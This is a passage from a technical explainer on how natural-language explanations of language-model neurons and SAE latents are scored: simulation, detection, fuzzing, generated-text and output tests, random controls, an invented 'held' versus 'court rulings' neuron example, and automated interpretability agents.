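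Most of OpenAI's explanations scored poorly, and even the high scores are less reassuring than they look. According to Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, each score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but the top five texts all contain "2000", so the mistake can only show up if a random text happens to contain "2001". If a fraction $q$ of the corpus texts do, the probability of this is

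$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q,$$

or about 0.5% if "2001" occurs in one text in a thousand. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

Paulo and colleagues say that researchers mix top and random texts in this way to get stable scores without the heavy computation of simulating a unit on hundreds of texts. They acknowledge that the mixing biases the scores.

### Sorting passages

Recall is the share of activating passages that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of passages fitting the explanation that activate the unit. EleutherAI's example is an SAE latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, and the reverse is true of "'stop' after 'don't'". EleutherAI considers simulation biased towards recall, so simulation tends to score "the word 'stop'" too highly.

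Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed detection, in which the scoring model only has to decide whether each passage activates the latent. An SAE latent is zero at nearly every token, so knowing where it is active accounts for most of its variation. (An MLP neuron is almost never exactly zero, so someone first has to choose a threshold.) With equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, the accuracy is

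$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(R + 1 - F),$$

where $R$ is the recall and $F$ is the share of non-activating passages that the model wrongly accepts.

Detection needs little output from the scoring model, so testing weak activations takes about as much compute as testing strong ones. But it reveals that an explanation is too broad only if the test includes enough non-activating passages that fit the explanation. Suppose the "stop" latent activates in one passage in 100,000, and "stop" occurs in other contexts in one passage in 1,000. If the non-activating passages are random and make up half the test, a scoring model given the explanation "the word 'stop'" wrongly accepts only 0.1% of them, for an accuracy of 0.9995. Yet about 99% of the passages in the corpus that contain "stop" don't activate the latent.

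*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one. AUC has the same weakness with rare concepts. The paper's version of simulation predicts one number per text instead of one per token, so "simulation scores" from different papers can measure different things. According to its subtitle, such pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores.

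In detection, the scoring model can succeed by recognizing the topic of a passage without identifying which token activates the latent. Fuzzing, also from Paulo and colleagues, tests whether the model can identify that token. The model sees passages with some tokens marked and has to decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. In the version on Neuronpedia, the wrongly marked passages have random tokens marked, in the same proportion as the activating ones. An explanation that names the right token but not its context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to run both.

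The marks can reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that simple rules based on the centre of a passage and the number of marks were more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B on fuzzing items. Pipelines often cut passages so that the highest activation falls in the middle, which would explain why position is a good clue. A poor explanation could get a good score if the scoring model uses the same clues.

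Paulo and colleagues also tried two methods that don't require a model to answer questions. The first measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict the text of activating passages, compared with non-activating ones. Paulo and colleagues found that this method agreed least with the others, and they think its set-up could be improved. The second, which is the fastest of their methods, uses the explanation as a search query and checks whether a small embedding model ranks activating passages higher than non-activating ones.

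### Explanations that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that most of these tests compare two lists of numbers: the unit's activation on each input, and how well each input fits the explanation. This let them compare 18 ways of turning the two lists into a score.

Two tests check each score by introducing a deliberate mistake into the explanation. The Missing Labels Test makes the explanation too narrow by removing a random half of the inputs that fit it, and the Extra Labels Test makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

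A simple example shows how these scores can fail. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. The table gives five of the scores for a perfect explanation and two faulty ones. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one. The mean difference is the average activation on inputs that fit the explanation minus the average on those that don't.

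| The explanation covers | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the activating inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| A random half of them | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 9.95 |
| All of them and as many others | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 5 |

Recall does not penalize the broad explanation. For the narrow explanation, precision does not fall, and the mean difference hardly changes because the missed activations are spread over so many other inputs. IoU and correlation fall for both explanations.

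In experiments on image and language models by Oikarinen and colleagues, only five scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC and the mean difference failed, as did correlation when calculated on a mixture of top and random texts. The last result matters most for language models, because it means that the problem with the usual simulation score is the choice of texts rather than the formula. Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, since a score that passes can still depend on a badly chosen set of inputs.

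### Writing new texts

A third approach is to write texts that fit the explanation and measure whether they activate the neuron. The texts need not occur in any corpus, so they can test rare cases such as "2001" directly. This approach mainly measures precision, because someone who writes texts from an explanation is unlikely to include a trigger that the explanation omits.

Huang and colleagues applied this test to 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall as well, the researchers searched a corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation.

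The explanations were among the best 0.6% by OpenAI's score, but their average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the strings that should have activated a neuron did not. The average recall was 0.50. One neuron was supposed to respond to four-digit years, but it activated on "1959" and not on "2003". The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations contained some information about their own neurons.

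Two details make the results look slightly worse than they are, though neither explains the low precision. Any activation above zero counted as a response, so an explanation that correctly described only the strong activations lost recall on the weak ones. The F1 scores had almost no correlation with the simulation scores (−0.1), but the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a strong relation would be hard to detect over such a narrow range.

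GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and later studies have used similar tests on newer models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each description, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent or neuron and five that should not. They took the highest activation in each sentence, and the description passed if the average of these was higher for the first five sentences than for the other five.

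This test is lenient because it checks only whether the mean difference is above zero, so a description that is far too narrow can pass. The pass rates for neurons and SAE latents are also not comparable. A useless description of a neuron should pass about half the time by chance, because one average has to be higher than the other, but a useless description of an SAE latent will usually fail, because the latent stays at zero on all ten sentences.

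*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used a stricter version for MLP neurons. Its method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights into directions called channels, each linked to a small set of vocabulary tokens. A language model describes each channel, and another prompt produces 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that do not. The description passes if the neuron's average activation is significantly higher on the texts that fit ($p < 0.05$).

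The researchers also tested completeness, or how many of a neuron's activating texts the channels account for. For each text, a judge saw the description of the best-matching channel and four descriptions from other neurons, then chose the one that best explained the activation. The table compares ROTATE with the better of two methods that split the same weights using SAE latents.

| Model and layer | Passed the new-text test: ROTATE | SAE | Random | Judge chose correctly: ROTATE | SAE | Random |
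|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% | 20% |

Units therefore respond to new texts that fit their descriptions, but far from reliably. In three of the four layers, 42% to 54% of ROTATE's descriptions failed.

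The random baseline is also high. If the two sets of texts had the same effect on a neuron, only 5% of descriptions should pass, but 17% to 25% did. One likely reason is that nearly any topic shifts a neuron's average activation slightly, and with 40 texts per set, even a small shift can be statistically significant. Passing shows that the topic makes some difference to the neuron's activation, which is a much weaker claim than that the neuron responds to it.

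The completeness figures need a correction for guessing. If the judge recognizes the right description for a share $r$ of the texts and picks at random among the five descriptions for the rest, its accuracy is $r + 0.2(1-r)$. Accuracies of 49% to 60% would then mean that it recognized the right description for 36% to 50% of the texts. All the texts came from each neuron's top 1,000 in a collection of 2 million tokens, roughly the top 0.05%. An explanation could therefore be complete by this measure and still miss nearly everything that activates the neuron moderately.

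### The choice of test texts

The main bias in these scores is that an explanation written from top-activating texts describes what those texts have in common, so it does well on other top-activating texts. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on data that wasn't used to write it. This prevents an explainer from succeeding by memorizing particular passages, but held-out passages from the top of the same ranking are still the same kind of text. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of image models, points out that most evaluations check only whether an explanation matches the top inputs, which measures recall at the top of the range but not precision.

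The invented kettle neuron shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the explanation is "boiling liquids" and the scoring model predicts an activation of 1 for the two strings about boiling water and overflowing kettles, and 0 for every other string.

| Test | Texts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Top five and five random inactive ones | 0.97 |
| Simulation | The whole corpus | 0.49 |
| Detection | Top 20 and 20 random inactive ones | 1.00 |
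| Detection | 20 random active and 20 random inactive ones | 0.52 on average |

The explanation and its predictions are the same in every row. The scores fall when the test includes the leases, which are 95% of the places where the neuron is active.

Optimized prompts have the same problem. If several searches return prompts like "kettle kettle boil steaming", an explainer might write "the word 'kettle', especially when repeated". This explanation would predict the activations on prompts from further searches very well, but it fits only three of the 9,473 places in the corpus where the neuron is active. Scoring on newly written texts doesn't solve the problem on its own, because the explanation determines what those texts are about.

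Refining explanations against a score can make the bias worse. If the test texts come from the top of the neuron's activation range, a procedure like the one from Liu and colleagues will favour the wording that best predicts high activations, even if it predicts lower ones less well. Bills and colleagues suggested a refinement that should help more, in which GPT-4 generates possible counterexamples and revises the explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

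Avrahamy and colleagues measured how the results depend on the test texts. For 150 Llama neurons, they merged ROTATE's channel descriptions into one description per neuron and sign of activation. A judge then chose whether this description or one from another method better explained a given activating text. One of the other descriptions was based on the neuron's top 20 texts and the tokens linked to its input weights. It nearly tied with ROTATE's on the top 100 texts from the Pile, but ROTATE's was clearly ahead on texts ranked 100 to 500 and on web pages from FineWeb. Against Transluce's descriptions, ROTATE won by the most on the texts ranked 100 to 500, where it won 63% to 69% of comparisons.

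This supports the idea that explanations from top texts lose some of their advantage lower in the range. However, the judge saw only activating texts, so the comparison did not penalize broad descriptions. ROTATE's descriptions combine up to 50 channels and may have won partly because they mention more things.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues report the most relevant scores for choosing between corpus search and optimization. Their generated texts led to worse explanations of SAE latents than corpus passages did. Explanations based on GCG, EPO or ADAPT prompts could score differently, because those searches produce much less fluent text.

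### Effects on the output

An explanation could score perfectly on all these tests without showing what the neuron does in the model. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The explanation "full stops" predicts the activations equally well in both cases.

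Huang and colleagues tested the effects by swapping activations between prompts. A model given "The year after 2023 is" should continue with "2024". The researchers ran this prompt again, but gave the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer "2001". The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected answer.

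They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They also swapped groups of neurons from the same layer, choosing the ones whose explanations scored highest for a concept such as verbs or places. In most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. For numbers, choosing by explanation worked better than choosing at random, but much worse than choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept in the test inputs. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect.

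The explanations may still predict activation correctly even though replacing single neurons had little effect. If hundreds of neurons represent the year together, replacing one should change little. The result for groups is stronger evidence against the explanations, because measuring activations on relevant inputs identified much more useful neurons than the explanations did.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed an output test for individual units. They fix the described unit's activation at a high value while the model continues prompts such as "I think", then do the same for two random units. A judge reads the three sets of texts and decides which one matches the description, so random guessing is right a third of the time. They adjust the activation values so that each unit changes the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount, because a larger change could make the texts easier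 to identify.

Descriptions from top-activating texts usually did better on the input test, while descriptions from the tokens a unit promotes did better on the output test. The largest differences were 15 to 30 percentage points, but others were much smaller. For latents in Gemma's residual stream, for example, descriptions based only on outputs came within 3.5 points of those from top-activating texts on the input test, so a unit's output effects can also be a good guide to what activates it.

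Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results. For example, one latent activates mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. The researchers compared input and output descriptions for 100 latents that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents, complemented each other for 23, and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description.

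Some units are easy to describe only by their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple pattern, and its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. A low input score can therefore mean that the researcher should describe the unit's effects rather than its inputs. However, Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, and fixing an activation at a high value throughout a text may produce effects that the unit never has in normal use.

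### Random controls

A score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of something that should fail. Researchers use three kinds of these controls, and each rules out a different mistake.

Pairing explanations with the wrong units tests whether an explanation is specific to its own unit. Huang and colleagues found that single neurons had an F1 score of 0.56 with their own explanations and 0.00 with mismatched ones. They also trained a linear classifier to predict from 16 neurons at once whether a string fits an explanation. It scored 0.73 using neurons with relevant explanations and 0.69 using random neurons, because with enough neurons to combine, it could detect the concept from almost any set.

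Comparing a unit's top-activating texts with those of a random direction in the same trained model tests whether the unit is special. In BERT, random directions produced lists of texts as coherent as those for individual coordinates, so the test gave no evidence that the coordinates were special.

Checking for a pattern in a network with random weights tests whether the pattern depends on anything the model learned. Cardoso and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025) for the finding that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for such networks. Some SAE latents from random language models also score highly, which is consistent with that finding.

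These scores may be correct. In an untrained transformer, the residual stream still contains the embedding of the current token, so a direction in it can be most active on one particular word. "Responds to the word 'Tuesday'" might then be a faithful explanation that predicts the activations very well, but it would reveal nothing about what the network had learned. The gap in scores between trained and random networks indicates how much of an explanation's success at predicting activations depends on training.

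Cardoso and colleagues argue that this problem is a reason to prefer optimization, because optimization builds inputs that cause activation and so avoids accidental associations in a fixed corpus. But a corpus passage also causes activation, since the model computes the activation from the passage. Neither kind of example establishes by itself which property of the text matters. Optimization does have an advantage when two properties nearly always occur together in the corpus, because the search can produce text that has one without the other.

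That advantage doesn't extend to random networks or random directions. A search only requires a number to maximize, whether or not training gave that number meaning, and EPO readily found prompts that aligned strongly with random directions in Pythia-12B. An explainer could find a pattern in those prompts as easily as in a list of corpus passages. To support the claim, someone would have to optimize prompts for SAE latents and for random directions, have the same model explain both, and show that the explanations of the latents predict activations on new texts much better than the explanations of the random directions do.

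## How do you decide between two explanations of the same neuron?

Two explanations of a neuron can contradict each other even though both do well on the usual tests. In an invented example, a language model reads an MLP neuron's top 20 texts and writes the explanation "court rulings". Several optimized prompts are mostly nonsense, but they all contain the word "held", which suggests a second explanation, "the word 'held'". The top 20 texts can't show which explanation is right, because they all come from court rulings and contain "held".

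The following procedure can usually separate two such explanations:

1. State the range of inputs that matters, and how high an activation counts as a response.
2. Write both explanations so that they can fail.
3. Find inputs for which they make different predictions.
4. Edit those inputs one element at a time and record the activations.
5. Repeat the test on a second corpus.
6. Weight the results by how often each kind of input naturally occurs.

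### Four kinds of sentence

Suppose both explanations are meant to cover ordinary English web text, and an activation above 2 counts as a response. "Court rulings" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which tokens should activate the neuron. A testable version is that the activation exceeds 2 at every token of any text that reports a court's decision. The testable version of the "held" explanation is that the activation exceeds 2 at that word in any text.

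The two predictions agree on court rulings that contain "held" and on texts with neither element. They differ when only one element is present, so those are the inputs worth testing. The table gives an example of each kind and the neuron's mean activation at the last word.

| Kind | Example | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | After a two-day hearing, the appeal court held | 6.0 |
| Word alone | After a two-day hike, the older guide held | 3.8 |
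| Setting alone | After a two-day hearing, the appeal court ruled | 0.3 |
| Neither | After a two-day hike, the older guide ruled | 0.1 |

The examples stop at the verb because later words can't affect the activation there. For the same reason, the text has to mention the court before "held".

Replacing "ruled" with "held" raises the activation by 5.7 in a court ruling and by 3.7 elsewhere. Adding the court setting raises it by 2.2 if the word is "held" but by only 0.2 if it isn't. If the two effects added up, the sentences with both would have a mean of $0.1 + 3.7 + 0.2 = 4.0$, but their actual mean is 6.0. So the word "held" triggers the neuron, and the court setting amplifies the response.

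One sentence of each kind would not be enough. If activations within each kind have a standard deviation of 1.5, 20 independent sentences per kind give the extra 2.0 a standard error of $2 \times 1.5/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.67$, which is just small enough to tell amplification from simple addition. Editing the same 20 sentences four ways, as in the table, should reduce the noise further.

The edit to the setting also changes the likely meaning of "held". A court that held something probably decided it, while a guide probably gripped it, so the word's meaning could be raising the activation rather than the court. To check, an investigator can add sentences such as "In his last book, the philosopher held" and "Outside the courtroom, the guard held". If the philosopher sentences average about 6 and the guard sentences about 3.8, the meaning matters, whereas the reverse result would point to the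 setting. Replacing "held" with "hold", "holding" and "upheld" would show whether related words also trigger the neuron.

### How often each kind occurs

The edited sentences show what the neuron can respond to, but not how much of its activity each kind of text accounts for. The investigator has to count tokens in a corpus to measure that.

| Kind | Tokens per million | Active tokens |
|---|---|---|
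| Both | 40 | 38 |
| Word alone | 160 | 150 |
| Setting alone | 4,000 | 12 |
| All other tokens | 995,800 | 5 |

The explanation "court rulings" covers 4,040 tokens, and the neuron is active at 50 of them, so its precision is 1.2%. The neuron is active at 205 tokens in all, so the recall is 24%. "Held" covers 200 tokens, and the neuron is active at 188 of them, which gives a precision of 94% and a recall of 92%.

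A test with random inactive texts would hardly reveal this difference, as with the "stop" latent. On the top 20 texts and 20 random inactive ones, "court rulings" would have an expected accuracy of 99.8%, almost the same as "held".

The threshold of 2 excludes the weak effect of the setting. The setting adds 0.2 at each of 4,000 tokens, or 800 in total, which is more than the 592 from "held" outside court rulings ($160 \times 3.7$). Someone who cares about total activation could reasonably give the setting more credit. Correlation gives large activations more weight, and it is still higher for "held" (0.96) than for the setting (0.27) if each token has the mean activation of its kind.

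Testing edited sentences can establish precision, but not recall. Suppose the investigator tests 50 random texts with neither element and none of them activates the neuron. At 95% confidence, up to 6% of such texts could still activate it, which would be about 60,000 active tokens per million. The investigator would have to run the model over a large corpus to show that the true number is 5 per million.

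An explanation's recall can change in a second corpus even if the neuron behaves in exactly the same way. In a collection made up entirely of court rulings, every token fits "court rulings", so the recall of that explanation rises to 100%, while its precision stays at 1.2%. The explanation "held" has a precision of 95% there, but its recall falls to 76% because about 3,000 active tokens per million contain other words. The web corpus had only 12 such tokens per million in court rulings, so the legal collection provides enough examples to find out what these words have in common. If the activation rates themselves change between corpora, as the patterns in BERT did, the explanation has to name the kind of text for which it holds.

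### The choice depends on the purpose

"Held" is the better explanation for predicting the neuron's ordinary behaviour. Adding "especially in court rulings" would raise the correlation only from 0.96 to 0.98, because 80% of occurrences of "held" are outside court rulings.

Neither explanation is enough to find the strongest possible trigger. The word and the court setting together activate the neuron more than the word alone does, and an optimizer might find something stronger still. The optimized prompts in this example left out the court setting, so the search probably stopped too early. Adding court wording to those prompts would be a quick way to check this.

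To explain the mechanism, an investigator must examine how the model computes the activation. In a gated MLP, the activation is a product of two factors, and each might detect a different element. If the first factor is 2.0 with "held" and 0.1 without it, and the second is 3.0 in a court ruling and 1.9 elsewhere, the four products are 6.0, 3.8, 0.3 and 0.2, very close to the measured means. But an earlier layer could have already combined the word and the setting. Recording both factors separately on the edited sentences would help distinguish these possibilities.

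ROTATE, the method from Avrahamy and colleagues that splits an MLP neuron's weights into channels, offers a further test. It finds the channels from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. The researchers then remove one channel $v$ from the weight vector $w$,

$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v,$$

where $v$ has length 1, and compare the neuron's activations before and after. In their experiments on Llama and Gemma models, removing a channel selectively suppressed the activations linked to it and preserved others. If the invented neuron had one channel for "held" and another for legal language, removing the first should nearly eliminate the response. Removing the second should lower the 6.0 to about 3.8 and leave the word-alone sentences unchanged.

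### What the evidence costs

One pass over a corpus can find top-activating texts for every neuron, while each optimization run produces prompts for only one, so which method takes less compute depends on how many units someone wants to study. An EPO run on Pythia-12B took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds. Cardoso and colleagues needed about 80 seconds per run for SAE latents in the smaller Gemma 2 2B, using an A40 processor.

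Transluce's corpus search took as much processor time as about 2,300 optimization runs at 200 seconds each, or 5,800 at 80 seconds. With ten runs per neuron to allow for failures, that is enough for very roughly 230 to 580 neurons. When a unit's top-activating texts are already online, looking them up takes almost no computation, so optimization saves computation mainly on new directions or SAE latents that nobody has catalogued.

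Testing the edited sentences takes very little compute compared with optimizing a prompt. Twenty sentences of each of the four kinds make 80 short texts, while one EPO run on Pythia-12B evaluates almost a thousand times as many. Most of the effort goes into thinking of the right sentences.

Another source of evidence that takes little compute is trying every token in the vocabulary in a short template. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. A single scan puts each of 255,994 tokens after the marker that starts a text, and it covers all latents at once. Some latents need further scans with other templates. On average, the model processed 0.59 million token positions to study one latent, compared with 4.72 million for Neuronpedia's corpus pass. For 100 latents, the total was 8.79 million, more than the corpus pass needed. At the average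 rate of follow-up scans, the two methods need the same number of token positions at about 51 latents.

These figures leave out the language model that plans the scans and writes the explanations. That model used about 0.76 million tokens per latent in the system's main tests, and it is far larger than Gemma 2 2B. For a single latent, it probably uses more compute than the scans save.

Vocabulary scans find single-word triggers easily, but they can miss triggers that depend on context. For one latent in layer 18, the first scan found no activating token. With "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated the latent, and "soundness" had the strongest activation, at 9.75. For the invented neuron, a scan would find "held" at once but would reveal the amplification only if the template mentioned a court.

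### Starting one method from the other

EPO can start from prompts that the user provides as well as from random tokens, so an investigator can take a top-activating text, cut it off at the token with the highest activation and start the search there. For the invented neuron, this search would begin at an activation of about 6 instead of near zero and would be much less likely to miss the trigger.

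The disadvantage is that the search may keep irrelevant details from the starting text. If every search starts from a court ruling, every optimized prompt may mention a court, whether or not the court affects the activation. It is therefore better to start some searches from moderately activating texts and others from random ones. If searches that start from the hiking guide repeatedly add a court, that is good evidence that the court setting raises the activation.

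An investigator can also search the corpus for what an optimized prompt turns up, as with the misspellings of "example". A search for "held" would find the 160 occurrences per million outside court rulings, which the list of top-activating texts leaves out.

### Agents that write their own test texts

Some recent systems automate much of this procedure by letting a language model write test texts, measure the activations and revise its explanation. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from ten top-activating texts per SAE latent. GPT-5 proposes several explanations and writes a text that should activate the latent if a given explanation is right. Depending on the activation, it accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text.

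Neuronpedia's explanation of one latent was English negative contractions with "n't". In SAGE's tests, "won't" and "don't" produced zero activation, so the system narrowed the explanation to "can't". The existing explanation of another latent was thread synchronization in programs, especially locks. SAGE's tests confirmed this for code in several languages, and "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate the latent. The programming setting is necessary for this latent to activate, whereas the invented neuron's setting only amplifies its activation.

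Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with Neuronpedia-style ones, which GPT-5 also wrote, for ten latents in each of four layers per model. The Qwen latents come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. They counted a new sentence as activating if it reached at least half the highest activation in the ten starting texts. The table averages their results over the four layers.

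| Model | New sentences that activated the latent: Neuronpedia | SAGE | Correlation on held-out texts: Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's explanations were much better for writing new activating sentences, a task similar to what the system does when revising them. The gains in predicting activations on held-out corpus texts were smaller, and close to zero for Qwen. This would happen if the tests mostly made explanations narrower. Sentences written from a narrow explanation reliably activate the latent, but the explanation may leave out other inputs that also activate it.

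InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), tests competing explanations more directly. For each explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 matched texts that should not, then orders the explanations by their average rank across seven measures. For one SAE latent in a Gemma 2 model, the first explanation was about expressing knowledge of technology and missed informal French, which all the revised explanations mentioned.

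Overall, revised explanations ranked first about as often as chance would predict, or less often. Up to four of them competed against one original. With four, a revised explanation would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. One came first for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o mini, the original therefore won for 36% of latents, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. The ranking also doesn't show whether the winner is any good, since one explanation has to come first even if all five are poor.

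The researchers also tried InterpAgent on MLP neurons in a model that OpenAI researchers had trained with most of its weights at zero. InterpAgent found neurons for several kinds of Python syntax, including some that people had already identified by hand. This is encouraging, but neurons in such models should be easier to explain than those in ordinary models.

The vocabulary scans described above are part of DAFI, an agent that also writes near misses, texts just outside the explanation that should leave the latent inactive. Its input score is the harmonic mean of two shares,

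$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B},$$

where $A$ is the share of matching texts that activate the latent and $B$ is the share of near misses that don't. On 100 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. Part of this gap may be due to practice, because DAFI can revise its explanations for up to ten rounds using this same score.

DAFI's final score was slightly higher when it started from corpus texts (91.4%) than from vocabulary scans (88.5%), but the scans sometimes added evidence. For one latent, most of Neuronpedia's 45 examples involved the English word "the". A scan found 22 activating tokens that were not in those examples, including "InThe" and the Italian "nei" and "nella". One of the resulting explanations, about Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", got a perfect input score even though it leaves out "InThe", which had the highest activation of the tokens reported.

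The input score can also be too high for a wrong explanation. Suppose an agent tests "court rulings" on the invented neuron by writing short reports of court decisions. If 70% of the reports happen to contain "held", about 67% will activate the neuron. If 98% of the near misses, such as texts about contracts or police work, leave it inactive, the score is 0.79. An agent could avoid this by also testing each matching text with one word replaced.

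An agent that revises an explanation using its own test texts also needs a separate final test. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) includes one, although its agents do the reverse task of finding an SAE latent that fits a given concept. They can submit up to 64 texts per request while they search, but the final evaluation uses texts they never see.

None of these agents uses a gradient-guided search such as EPO to find new triggers. They get their first ideas from top-activating texts, vocabulary scans or groups of prompts on a given topic, so they could miss a trigger that is rare in the corpus and several words long. Giving them optimized prompts as well would help, since an agent could then test both "court rulings" and "held".
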